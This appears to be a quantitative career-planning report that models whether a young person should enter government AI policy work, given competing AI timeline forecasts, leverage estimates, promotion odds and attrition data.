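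A master's degree takes two years but saves a civil servant about a year in promotions, so the net delay is about one year. Under the hazards in the growth table, that delay reduces expected impact by roughly 6–9%, and the degree would have to raise later impact by about 6–10% to compensate. It might well do so for someone aiming at senior roles that require an advanced degree, but probably not for someone who plans to leave before reaching that level.

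The tie in Multiplier between a master's degree and an entry-level job depended on arrival in exactly seven years. If seven years is instead the median under a constant annual hazard of about 9.4%, a two-year delay removes 18% of expected influence over a 40-year career, assuming constant influence each year. The degree raises influence by 40% in each later year, so it comes out about 14% ahead (own arithmetic).

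### Projects that pay off once

Ord's book is a simpler case than a career because its benefits arrive together after about five years. It has a 1 in 5 chance of coming out too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. More generally, such a project keeps 1 − p of its value, where p is the chance that transformative AI arrives first. It still beats a project with immediate benefits if it would do more than 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as much good when it succeeds in time. That multiple is 1.25 when p is 20%, 2 when p is 50%, and only 10 even when p is 90%.

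If the book is delayed by a year, AI has one more year to arrive before the book can take effect. In the distribution that Forethought published for Ord, the cumulative chance of arrival rises by a little over 4 percentage points a year at that stage. The delay would therefore lower the book's chance of taking effect in time from about 80% to 76%, a relative loss of 5% (own arithmetic), which is close to the loss from delaying a whole career by a year.

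Ord extended the argument to careers in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value but is still the better choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. Ord thinks people with a rare chance to rise to influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first, and that those who can achieve something now should carry on.

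For a government career, the multiple must include the odds of promotion as well as the influence of the post. With an influence ratio of 3, a 5% chance of reaching a top post (an invented figure) is worth 1.35 times as much as a junior post (27 × 0.05). That makes up for a 20% chance of arriving too late, but not a 50% chance. Ord's multiple of 10 or 100 therefore applies to someone who already has good odds of reaching a senior post, and few new entrants have such odds.

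Wiblin's interview also covers how people expect to feel like a "chump" if they spend years on something that AI suddenly makes obsolete. Ord argues that this feeling doesn't show the decision was wrong in expectation. In the front-loaded case, someone on Todd's growth curve has a 62% chance of transformative AI arriving within six years, when they would have achieved at most 13 units of impact. The expected value of the same career is 448 units (own arithmetic). Most people who chose it would achieve little, but it could still have been their best option.

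## When the important decisions fall and when one person's work counts most

The calculations so far count a person's work only until transformative AI arrives. They also treat a year of influence in 2028 as worth the same as one in 2038, provided AI has not arrived by then. Both assumptions are doubtful. Governments will probably still have important decisions to make after AI arrives, and one official's work may have more effect in the next two years, while few others are paying attention, than in the 2030s.

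### Arrival is not a deadline

In *Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog Multiplier, Trevor Levin argues that someone planning a career needs a forecast of when people will make the most important decisions about AI (tlevin, 2026). Some of these decisions will come shortly before or after a company builds AI that could threaten human survival. If humanity gets through that, it will still have to decide what to use AI for. Levin also wrote the 2022 footnote on delay, and this post is the source of the tie between a master's degree and an entry-level job.

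A law that requires safety tests before a company trains a model helps only if it is in force before the training starts, so the aides who draft it do their most important work a year or more before AI arrives. Decisions about who controls an economy run mostly by AI could come several years after it arrives.

Decision importance is the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in a given period. Levin reports shares from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These are later than Greenblatt's forecasts of AI itself, which Levin puts at roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. If decisions are spread evenly within each period, half of them fall after the end of 2034, almost four years after the median date for automation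 (this report's calculation).

A modeler who has only a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can make a rough estimate of the share of important decisions in each period by guessing the lag between arrival and those decisions. Kokotajlo's older distribution gives arrival probabilities of roughly 28%, 35%, 13% and 24% for the same periods. If half of the decisions come in the presidential term in which transformative AI arrives and half in the next one (an invented split), the decision shares are 14%, 31.5%, 24% and 30.5%, which is fairly close to Greenblatt's. If the second half come in the term before arrival instead, 28 + 17.5, or about 46%, of the decisions fall before 2029, including any that people have already made (own arithmetic). The same arrival forecast therefore puts 14% to 46% of the decisions before 2029, depending on a lag that hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

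In the snapshot formula, each period's share of decision importance replaces P(t), the chance that AI arrives in that period. The modeler shouldn't also multiply by the chance that AI has not arrived yet, because the shares already average over arrival dates. The share for the late years should cover only decisions that people in government can still make, and there are none if AI has taken control.

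### The master's degree, recalculated

In Levin's example, an entry-level policy job and a two-year master's, both starting in January 2027, lead to the same total impact if AI arrives at the end of 2033. Levin assumes that the person's yearly impact is constant, except that the degree raises it by 40% until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their record matters more. When Levin replaced the single arrival date with a distribution of dates, the degree came out barely ahead.

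With Greenblatt's decision shares, the degree wins by slightly more:

- Job at once: 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.60
- Degree first: 1.4 × (0.25 + 0.20) = 0.63

The years after 2036 would add 0.40 to both totals, so they don't affect the choice. The student misses the 15% of decisions that fall before 2029 but gains 40% on the next 45%, which is worth 18%.

Levin then adds leverage, how much difference one person's work makes in one timeline scenario compared with another. Levin sets it at 3 for scenarios before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and one third after that. Each period's weight is its decision importance multiplied by its leverage.

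| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 0.45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 0.13 | 13% |

The job is now worth 0.87 (the sum of the first three shares) and the degree 0.61 (1.4 times the sum of the second and third). Almost half the total weight falls in the two years the student spends at university.

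Writing D(t) for decision importance and L(t) for leverage, the full formula for a career becomes:

value = Σ over periods t of D(t) × L(t) × [ Σ over ranks r of H(r, t) × I(r) ]

### How much leverage it takes to change the verdict

Without leverage, the degree leads only slightly. The job overtakes it when 0.15 × L is greater than 0.18, so leverage before 2029 only has to exceed 1.2, far below 3 (own arithmetic). At a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double the person's yearly influence to break even. The figure of one third for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then.

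The next table changes some of the example's other assumptions. The inputs are invented and the arithmetic is this report's own.

| Change to the example | Leverage at which the job overtakes the degree |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| 3 of the 15 points fall in 2026, before the degree starts | 1.5 |
| The 40% gain continues after 2036 | 1.6 |
| The student keeps a third of a full-time employee's influence while studying | 1.8 |
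| All three | 2.9 |

Any one of these changes leaves the job ahead at Levin's leverage of 3, but all three together make it almost a tie. A part-time degree alongside a policy job is therefore much easier to justify than two years away from work.

Levin admits that the leverage figures are "quite possibly" completely wrong. Levin crudely adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, and thought the arguments for larger and smaller differences in leverage were about equally good. The weak evidence matters less for the master's than for a closer decision, because the estimate of 3 could be more than twice the true figure without changing the result.

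The decision shares are just as uncertain. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, and called such guesses unstable. If the share of decisions before 2029 rose from 15% to just over 17%, with the increase taken from 2029–2036, the degree would have the lower expected value even with no leverage (own arithmetic). Since a change of about two points would reverse the verdict, a forecast that can move by nearly 15 points in one revision can't support it.

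Levin does not rule out getting a master's. The degree is fairly flexible, since it is still useful if AI does not arrive before 2029. Research aimed at late arrival is less promising by this reasoning, because others will have time to do it and the researcher has to guess what AI will look like by then. The assumption that influence stays constant also favors starting work at once. Someone who wins promotions will have more influence in the 2030s, so a degree that increases that influence will add more.

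### Neglect and clearer targets

Levin borrows two arguments from Greenblatt for why one person's work has more leverage if AI arrives soon. First, if AI arrives late, many more people, including heads of government, will have begun to work on its risks, and earlier efforts will have had time to succeed. Second, people can aim their work better if AI arrives soon, because they already know which companies and countries are likely to build it, roughly how it will work and who will be in office.

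In a comment of 31 March 2023 on Lawsen's post about PhDs, Benjamin Todd estimated how much neglect raises the value of early work. Todd thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. A year of community-building would then be worth 10–20% more if done a year earlier. Todd concluded that a year of labor in 2023 could be worth 3–10 times as much as one a decade later.

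Growth of 10–20% a year compounds to a factor of between 2.6 and 6.2 over ten years, and a factor of 10 needs about 26% a year (own arithmetic). The top of Todd's range therefore requires the community to keep growing faster than 20% for much of the decade. Even so, the master's degree loses at a much lower rate. If each period counts at its midpoint, the degree and the job tie when a year's work is worth 4% more than the same work a year later:

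0.4 × (0.25 ÷ 1.04³ + 0.20 ÷ 1.04⁷) ≈ 0.15

The left side is what the degree adds in 2029–2036, and the right side is what the student misses before 2029. A rate of 4% a year compounds to a factor of about 1.5 over ten years, half of Todd's lowest figure. But Todd's growth rates describe recruitment, and a junior analyst in a federal department recruits very few people.

Todd also argued that people should act as if AI will arrive sooner than they expect. If early, middle and late arrival each had a one-third chance, the best division of effort might be 70%, 15% and 15%. That implies a leverage of about 4.7 for the early scenario (70 ÷ 15, this report's calculation), higher than Levin's 3. But Todd's early scenario covered the ten years from 2023 to early 2033, so it included both the years that the student would miss and half of the years in which the degree would help.

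Lawsen agreed that neglect belonged in the model but replied that Todd had left out several effects that favor later work. Work done after AI arrives probably has some value. People working shortly before it arrives will know much better what they are dealing with. Research leaders' work may also become more effective as the field grows, because most newcomers are junior and need direction. Todd accepted that work could become more valuable closer to AI's arrival.

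The last of Lawsen's effects probably applies to government too. In 2036, a senior official with 20 staff who understand AI can do more than the same official could with two in 2028. If AI policy keeps attracting junior people, an additional analyst becomes less valuable and someone who can lead analysts becomes more valuable.

### Early work and early scenarios

Todd compared work done now with work done later, while Levin compared a world where AI arrives soon with one where it arrives late. The two comparisons can point in opposite directions. Todd observed that ten people working for ten years achieve far more than 100 people working for one, because many tasks have to happen in order, and took this as a reason to start now. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, treats the same fact as a reason to focus on late arrival, because some international agreements need so many steps that they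 can succeed only with plenty of time. Both can be right, since someone who wants a treaty on AI should start work on it now, even though most of the benefit comes if AI arrives late.

How neglected the work is also depends on what other people are doing. Ord's essay for Forethought accepts that direct work on AI safety and governance is probably worth more now because so few people do it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. But Ord suspects that people already in the field have gone beyond hedging against AI arriving early and may be betting on it. If they have, one more person preparing for 2028 adds less than the world's general neglect of the work would suggest. Levin was not sure that the field's current division of effort differed much from the one the leverage-weighted shares imply.

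Which timelines to focus on also depends on how likely catastrophe is. Delaney points out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early, and so should focus on early scenarios. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see hope only in scenarios where AI arrives late, and should work on those.

On the standard S-shaped success curve, the effect of a little extra work is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of catastrophe, so work matters most when p is 50%. The table applies this formula to invented values of p (own arithmetic).

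| View of the risk | Risk if AI arrives early | Risk if AI arrives late | Where extra work does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly optimistic | 40% | 5% | Early, by a factor of 5 (0.24 ÷ 0.0475) |
| Very pessimistic | 99% | 80% | Late, by a factor of 16 (0.16 ÷ 0.0099) |

Both views hold that early arrival is more dangerous, yet they disagree completely about leverage. Levin's 3 fits someone nearer the optimistic row.

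### Forethought's case for later scenarios

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely get there first, and most governments will not yet have adopted much AI or signed any binding agreement about it. If it happens by the end of 2035, governments will have had years to get used to AI, but China may be ahead and today's leading companies may have fallen behind. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly after automation, giving institutions longer to respond.

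Taylor and MacAskill define the value of reducing takeover risk as a product:

value = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

Neglect and clear targets affect only how much a person can reduce the risk. The value of the future can also differ between scenarios, so the two researchers each estimated that value as the chance of avoiding four kinds of failure. The chance for each kind is conditional on people having avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

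| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Having enough people with good values in power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
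| All four (own arithmetic) | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.042 |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.157. With that correction, the future on Taylor's figures is worth about 75% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, instead of 93% more.

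Taylor and MacAskill say the 2027 scenario has lower value mainly because there is a greater danger that a few people seize power. In their table, though, that danger alone makes 2035 only 5% better by Taylor's estimates and 8% better by MacAskill's. The rows on values and moral reflection contribute more, and these are the hardest to estimate. Taylor calls those numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure of the last row. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first.

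The estimate also assumes that nearly all the value of the future lies in the very best outcomes. Someone who values a decent future almost as much has less reason to apply the 30–50% figure.

Even taken at face value, the estimate doesn't make the master's degree the better choice. Dividing Levin's leverage of 3 by 1.3 to 1.5 gives 2.0 to 2.3, still well above the threshold of 1.2. (This is our own arithmetic, and it treats Forethought's 2027 and 2035 scenarios as matching Levin's periods.) The degree would come out ahead only if leverage before this correction were below about 1.6 to 1.8.

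Forethought reaches a different conclusion about improving the future in other ways, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI or helping the public tell what is true. This work matters only if there is no takeover, so its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If that chance were 60% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one (invented figures), the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in 2045. Taylor and MacAskill could not tell whether larger improvements would be possible in early or late scenarios. They tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus on scenarios where arrival is more than ten years away.

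Much of officials' work on AI is of this kind. An official who wants to limit how much power a president or a company can gain from AI has reason to set leverage before 2029 well below 3, and to doubt that it falls to a third after 2036. Levin's figures are more plausible for a colleague who tests models for signs that they would resist human control.

### Who can use the early leverage

Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well, and can do direct work at once, should concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because it takes time to start organisations and train the people they would fund. A White House adviser who drafts AI rules clearly belongs in the first group. The 24-year-old is closer to the funders' position, at least for the first year or two, because what they can offer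 takes years to put to use.

Leverage multiplies whatever influence a person has at the time. With an influence ratio of 3, a junior post at a leverage of 3 is worth only as much as a middle-ranking post at a leverage of 1. One reason Delaney lists for focusing on later arrival is that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more senior jobs by then. Promotion already raises H(r, t) and I(r) in this model, so raising L(t) for it too would count the same advantage twice. Forethought's point that a growing community will have more money and staff in 2035 is about what the whole community can achieve, and does not mean that one more member will achieve more.

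Junior offices gain the most value if transformative AI arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill give the example of candidates for state or relatively junior national office, who are more worth supporting in the 2035 and 2045 scenarios because they can use these posts as stepping stones. In Neyman's estimate for Alex Bores, half the value of the seat in Congress came from what Bores might do elsewhere, mostly in higher office. If transformative AI arrived before Bores could move on, that half would disappear and the value would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 (own arithmetic). An entry-level job in a department would probably lose a larger share, because most of its value comes from the later jobs it leads to.

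Late arrival also makes governments more likely to control AI projects, according to Taylor and MacAskill. They count this as a loss for the AI safety community, which has close ties to today's leading companies and would find it harder to reach the people running a government project. But it could be a gain for someone who had spent 15 years in government.

China's better prospects in the later scenarios reduce that gain for Americans. MacAskill gives the United States a 95% chance of winning the race to advanced AI in the 2027 scenario, 80% in the 2035 one and 50% in the 2045 one. If an American official's work counted only when the United States was ahead, this alone would make leverage in the 2045 scenario about half of that in the 2027 scenario (50 ÷ 95, own arithmetic). That assumption overstates the reduction, because treaties and export controls would matter a great deal if China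 were ahead.

The present administration is another reason to be cautious about assuming high leverage before 2029. Delaney notes that anyone who thinks this administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules should give more weight to later arrival. Levin's figure of 3 is the same for all employers. If that figure is right for AI policy work in general, but a federal employee can achieve less before 2029 than under a later president, the master's degree would beat a federal job when the employee could achieve less than 40% as much as under a later president (1.2 ÷ 3, own arithmetic). Policy work inside an AI company, which Delaney thinks can matter even if AI arrives very soon, would not need this discount.

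Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early arrival are slightly stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, while calling this very simplistic. In Kokotajlo's older forecast, the 30th percentile falls in early 2029, when the 24-year-old is still junior. In Ord's, it falls in 2033, when they may have reached the middle rank. In the expert panel's, it falls around 2044, which leaves enough time to reach a senior post even through the career civil service. These dates are this report's own estimates, interpolated linearly between the published points.

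## A full estimate worked through, and the inputs that change its verdict

Every input now has at least a rough value, so we can work out the 24-year-old's choice in full. The table is a snapshot model of a government career that starts in January 2027. The influence ratio is 3, so the four ranks count as 1, 3, 9 and 27 after accounting for the replacement effect. The probabilities for each rank are illustrative, and all the arithmetic in this section is this report's own.

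| Transformative AI arrives | Junior | Middle | Senior | Top | Expected influence | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1.1 | 28% | 0.31 |
| 2029–2032 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0% | 2.3 | 35% | 0.81 |
| 2033–2036 | 25% | 45% | 25% | 5% | 5.2 | 13% | 0.68 |
| After 2036 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 8.4 | 24% | 2.02 |
| Total | | | | | | 100% | 3.8 |

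In the third row, for example, expected influence is 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.05 × 27 = 5.2, and 13% of that is 0.68.

The probabilities come from Ord's essay for Forethought, where he read them from Kokotajlo's older forecast. Rescaling them, as before, for the part of 2026 that has passed would raise the total only to 3.9, so this estimate uses the published figures unchanged.

A total of 3.8 means the think tank would have to give the 24-year-old a constant influence of 3.8 from the first day to match government. That is a little more than a middle-ranking official has.

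The late tail has 24% of the probability but accounts for 53% of the value. Someone who planned around Kokotajlo's median year, 2030, would use only the second row and value the career at 2.3, about 40% too low.

### The same career under other forecasts

Kokotajlo's older forecast is well out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the AI Futures Project's August forecasts on 10 November, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Members now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They all think AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the member who expects AI soonest, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

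The new range stops at the end of 2027, a year before the first period ends. For 2028, the table uses an invented figure of 30% of the remaining probability, and for the later terms it keeps the older forecast's conditional chances. For Erdil, it uses the 20% chance before 2029 and the 2040 median from the debate that Patel hosted, with a straight line between them. Those two figures are for slightly different events, so that row is rougher than the others.

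| Forecast | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Value of the career | Share from the late tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November, highest | 76% | 12% | 4% | 8% | 2.0 | 34% |
| AI Futures Project, November, lowest | 55% | 22% | 8% | 15% | 2.8 | 45% |
| Kokotajlo, August, extended | 50% | 24% | 9% | 17% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Kokotajlo, older | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 3.8 | 53% |
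| Erdil | 20% | 11% | 11% | 58% | 5.9 | 82% |
| Ord | 10% | 19% | 17% | 54% | 6.0 | 76% |
| Expert panel | 4% | 7% | 6% | 83% | 7.5 | 93% |

Even in the top row, the 8% chance that AI arrives late accounts for a third of the career's value. But the career is worth only about half of what it was under Kokotajlo's older forecast, and a think-tank job worth 3 would be clearly better.

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow it down enough to make Ord's distribution the right one (an invented assumption). The highest November forecast then gives 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 6.0 = 3.0. Half of that comes from the slowdown case, so even someone with very early forecasts can't rule government out without considering how likely a slowdown is.

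### Changing one input at a time

The next table goes back to Kokotajlo's older forecast and changes one other input in each row.

| Change | Value of the career |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| Influence ratio of 2 | 2.0 |
| Influence ratio of 5 | 10.7 |
| Promotion four years slower | 2.2 |
| Government half as relevant after 2036 | 2.8 |
| Cumulative model | 3.7–4.4 |

The influence ratio has by far the largest effect, but part of that effect comes from the unit, which is one junior official's influence. A higher ratio makes every post above the junior rank worth more in that unit. If the think-tank job is as influential as a middle-ranking post, it is worth 2, 3 or 5 under the three ratios. Government is then worth 1.0, 1.3 or 2.1 times as much as the think tank, so the ratio changes the comparison about twofold rather than fivefold. The 24-year-old should therefore value the think-tank job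 by the government post it most resembles, and let that value change with the ratio.

With slower promotion, each period after the first has the expected influence of the period before it, so the four figures become 1.1, 1.1, 2.3 and 5.2, and the career loses about 40% of its value. A fast route through Congress is roughly four years shorter than an ordinary one, so the choice of first employer may matter as much as the choice between government and the think tank.

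Halving government's relevance after 2036 represents a world in which companies or another country make most of the decisions by then. This lowers the total value by only about a quarter, even though more than half of it comes from those years, because half of that later value remains.

The cumulative model uses the number of years the person can expect to work before transformative AI arrives. If arrival comes halfway through a period on average, the expected working time is about 1.7 years before 2029, 2.2 in 2029–2032 and 1.2 in 2033–2036. The late tail adds 24% of the time the person works after 2036. If they work ten years after 2036, the tail adds 2.4 years and average influence across all the years is 4.4. If they work five, average influence is 3.7. The choice between the two models reversed the verdict in the two-period example but makes little difference here.

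### Adding leverage

Trevor Levin, writing as tlevin, set leverage at 3 before 2029, 1 in 2029–2036 and one third after that. Leverage multiplies the think tank's influence as well as government's, so the break-even value is a weighted average, with each period's weight equal to its probability times its leverage:

(0.84 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 2.3 + 0.13 × 5.2 + 0.08 × 8.4) ÷ (0.84 + 0.35 + 0.13 + 0.08) = 3.08 ÷ 1.40 = 2.2

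The break-even value falls from 3.8 to 2.2, and the late tail's share of the career's value falls from 53% to 22%. With Ord's distribution, the break-even value falls from 6.0 to 3.8. The table compares government with think-tank jobs worth 3 and 4.

| Forecast | No leverage | Levin's leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, older | 3.8: government beats 3 but not 4 | 2.2: government beats neither |
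| Ord | 6.0: government beats both | 3.8: government beats 3 but not 4 |

If the think tank is worth 3, government is the better choice for the 24-year-old in three of the four cells, and the think tank is better only with both the earlier forecast and the leverage figures. If the think tank is worth 4, government is better only with the later forecast and no leverage. Changing the think tank's value by one junior official's influence therefore matters about as much as the choice of forecaster.

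Weighting late years at one third changes the choice here, though it didn't in the master's degree example. With Kokotajlo's older forecast, cutting the late weight to one third while leaving the early weight at 1 lowers the break-even value to 2.9, so a think-tank job worth 3 becomes the better choice. Raising the early weight to 3 while leaving the late weight at 1 lowers the break-even value to 2.8. With the late weight at 1, the verdict changes once the early weight, which represents leverage before 2029, exceeds about 2.5.

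Leverage also separates Erdil's forecast from Ord's, though both could be summarized as "long timelines." Without leverage, the career has nearly the same value under each, 5.9 for Erdil's and 6.0 for Ord's. With leverage, the value falls to 3.1 for Erdil's and 3.8 for Ord's. The drop is larger for Erdil's because it gives twice as much probability to the years before 2029.

The snapshot model can also use decision importance instead of arrival dates. Greenblatt's shares of 15%, 25%, 20% and 40% give a break-even value of 5.1 without leverage and 3.1 with it. With leverage included, a think-tank job worth 3 is close to a tie, and one worth 4 wins.

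### When the late tail decides the verdict

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036, the government career is worth about 2.4 on average under Kokotajlo's older forecast. If it arrives later, the career is worth 8.4. The probability of a later arrival can therefore change the verdict only if the alternative job is worth between 2.4 and 8.4. Whatever that probability is, the government career beats a job worth 2 and loses to a job worth 9.

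Between the two, there is a threshold for each alternative. Let q be the probability in the late tail, with the earlier periods keeping their proportions. The career is worth 2.35 × (1 − q) + 8.4 × q, which gives these thresholds:

| Constant influence of the alternative | Late tail needed for government to win |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 44% |

Against an alternative worth 3, the threshold for the late tail is 11%, and only the highest November forecast, with 8%, falls below it. Against an alternative worth 4, Kokotajlo's older forecast of 24% falls just below the threshold and Ord's 54% is well above it, so people who trust Kokotajlo's forecast should choose a different job from those who trust Ord's. With Levin's leverage, the 11% threshold rises to 53%.

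A forecaster's median is a poor guide to which side of the threshold they are on. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives its three authors' median dates for an Automated Coder, which range over just over two years, from November 2027 to January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. An Automated Coder comes before transformative AI, so these are not late tails in the sense used here, but they show how much people with similar medians can differ about late arrival. Moving ten percentage points of probability from before 2029 to after 2036 adds 0.73 to the value of the career, so it's worth asking a forecaster for a 90th percentile as well as a median.

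About half of the 54% that Ord places in the late tail falls after the 24-year-old reaches 67, when neither job has any influence. If only 26 points fall within the career, the break-even value drops from 6.0 to 5.0, or from 3.8 to 3.2 with leverage. The government job still comes out ahead in the same cells of the two-by-two table, but with leverage it only narrowly beats a job worth 3.

Another way to handle the tail is to require that a plan work whether AI arrives early or late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A newcomer's government career nearly fails the first half of the test because its influence in 2027 is close to 1. A two-year project designed for the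 present administration fails the second half.

The test makes sense for a whole society's plan for superintelligence, Mowshowitz's main subject, because a society unprepared for its arrival in 2027 may get no second chance. It is too strict for one person's career, because other people are already preparing for 2027, and a 24-year-old whose plan does poorly if AI arrives then has lost only their own small contribution.

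### Checking the rank chances

The newcomer's illustrative chances of holding a senior post (25%) or a top post (5%) in 2033–2036 are far higher than the promotion data suggest. The newcomer would reach the earliest senior jobs in Congress in about 2035, according to Congressional Research Service figures, and the average civil servant reaches senior rank only in the 2040s.

The 15% chance of a top post after 2036 is just as generous. A seat in Congress is about as hard to reach, though it is outside this career ladder, and a staffer who hopes for one has perhaps a 1 in 40 chance of ever winning it. 80,000 Hours thought the most politically savvy staffers and law graduates might do better than 1 in 10. These are lifetime chances, so the chance of success within a given period, which the model requires, is lower.

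The illustrative chances also add up to 100% in every period, which means nobody ever leaves. According to the *Congressional Capacity Brief*, a summary of congressional staff data, the average tenure on Capitol Hill is 3.1 years and about 65% of staffers plan to leave within five years. Many of them want another government job, but only 55% of staffers want to stay in the public sector.

The chances in the next table are still invented, but they are closer to these figures. In the table, about 45% of entrants have left government by the mid-2030s, and 9% hold a senior or top post after 2036.

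| Transformative AI arrives | Junior | Middle | Senior | Top | Left | Expected influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.10 |
| 2029–2032 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 1.35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 34% | 1% | 0% | 45% | 1.31 |
| After 2036 | 10% | 26% | 8% | 1% | 55% | 1.87 |

The government career's value falls from 3.8 to 1.4 under Kokotajlo's older forecast, and from 6.0 to 1.6 under Ord's. Using Levin's figure for leverage lowers these values further, to 1.2 and 1.4. Departures cancel most of the gain from promotions, so expected influence hardly grows over time, and a later arrival of transformative AI adds little value. A think-tank job worth 3 is better than the government career in all four cases.

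That comparison slightly favors the think tank, because it assumes that nobody leaves it. If people leave both careers at the same rate, the think-tank post has to be worth between 1.4 and 2.8 to break even, depending on the forecast and leverage. A post worth 3 still comes out ahead in every cell, but by much less under Ord's forecast without leverage.

Assigning zero influence to people who leave government is also too harsh. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* cites research on lobbyists who used to work in government, often as congressional staff. When two sides opposed each other on an issue, the side with more of these lobbyists won 63% of the time. If each person who left kept the influence of a junior official, the career would be worth 1.7 under Kokotajlo's older forecast.

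So the original estimate of 3.8 fits someone who is almost sure to keep rising, and 1.4 is more accurate for an ordinary entrant. Some people do keep rising, as George Tenet did from legislative assistant to Director of Central Intelligence. But a 24-year-old can't tell in January 2027 that they will be one of them, and should probably use a figure near the top of the range only if people who know government well have told them they are exceptional.

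An alternative worth 3 is also a lot to expect from a first job, because it means having as much influence as an experienced committee aide from the start. *Congressional staffing* offers a rough comparison in money. The organisation heard of several cases in which staff on an appropriations committee, which sets agency budgets, had changed an agency's budget by about $100 million. A senior government employee thought this was as good as moving about $50 million to similarly promising programs outside government. Program officers at foundations, who choose which projects get grants, influence up to $10–20 million a year.

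Suppose an aide brings about one such change every three years (an invented rate), equivalent to about $17 million a year in outside money. If the aide's influence is 3, a program officer's is roughly 1.8–3.6. But program officers are rarely fresh graduates, and budgets are a poor measure of influence on AI. A new think-tank analyst is probably well below 3, and for an ordinary entrant, that job and an entry-level government post may be about equal.

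### Which inputs matter most

The table ranks each input by how much the career's value changes across the range tested. Each test starts from the illustrative estimate of 3.8.

| Input | Range tested | Value of the career | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence ratio | 2 to 5 | 2.0–10.7 | 5.3 |
| Timeline distribution | Highest November forecast to expert panel | 2.0–7.5 | 3.8 |
| Rank chances | Nearer the data, or illustrative | 1.4–3.8 | 2.7 |
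| Leverage | Levin's figures, or none | 2.2–3.8 | 1.7 |
| Speed of promotion | Four years slower, or as assumed | 2.2–3.8 | 1.7 |
| Relevance after 2036 | Half or full | 2.8–3.8 | 1.4 |
| Type of model | Cumulative or snapshot | 3.7–4.4 | 1.2 |

The ranking of the inputs by effect depends partly on the range given to each. If the alternative's value varies with the influence ratio, the ratio's effect falls to about twofold and the timeline has the largest effect.

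The rank chances affect how much the other inputs matter, so they deserve more attention than their third place suggests. With the lower chances, raising the influence ratio from 2 to 5 increases the career's value from 1.0 to 2.4, and replacing the highest November forecast with the expert panel's increases it from 1.2 to 1.8. No single change to the ratio or the forecast makes government better than an alternative worth 3 at these chances. Timelines therefore matter much less to the decision for someone with poor odds of promotion than for someone with excellent odds.

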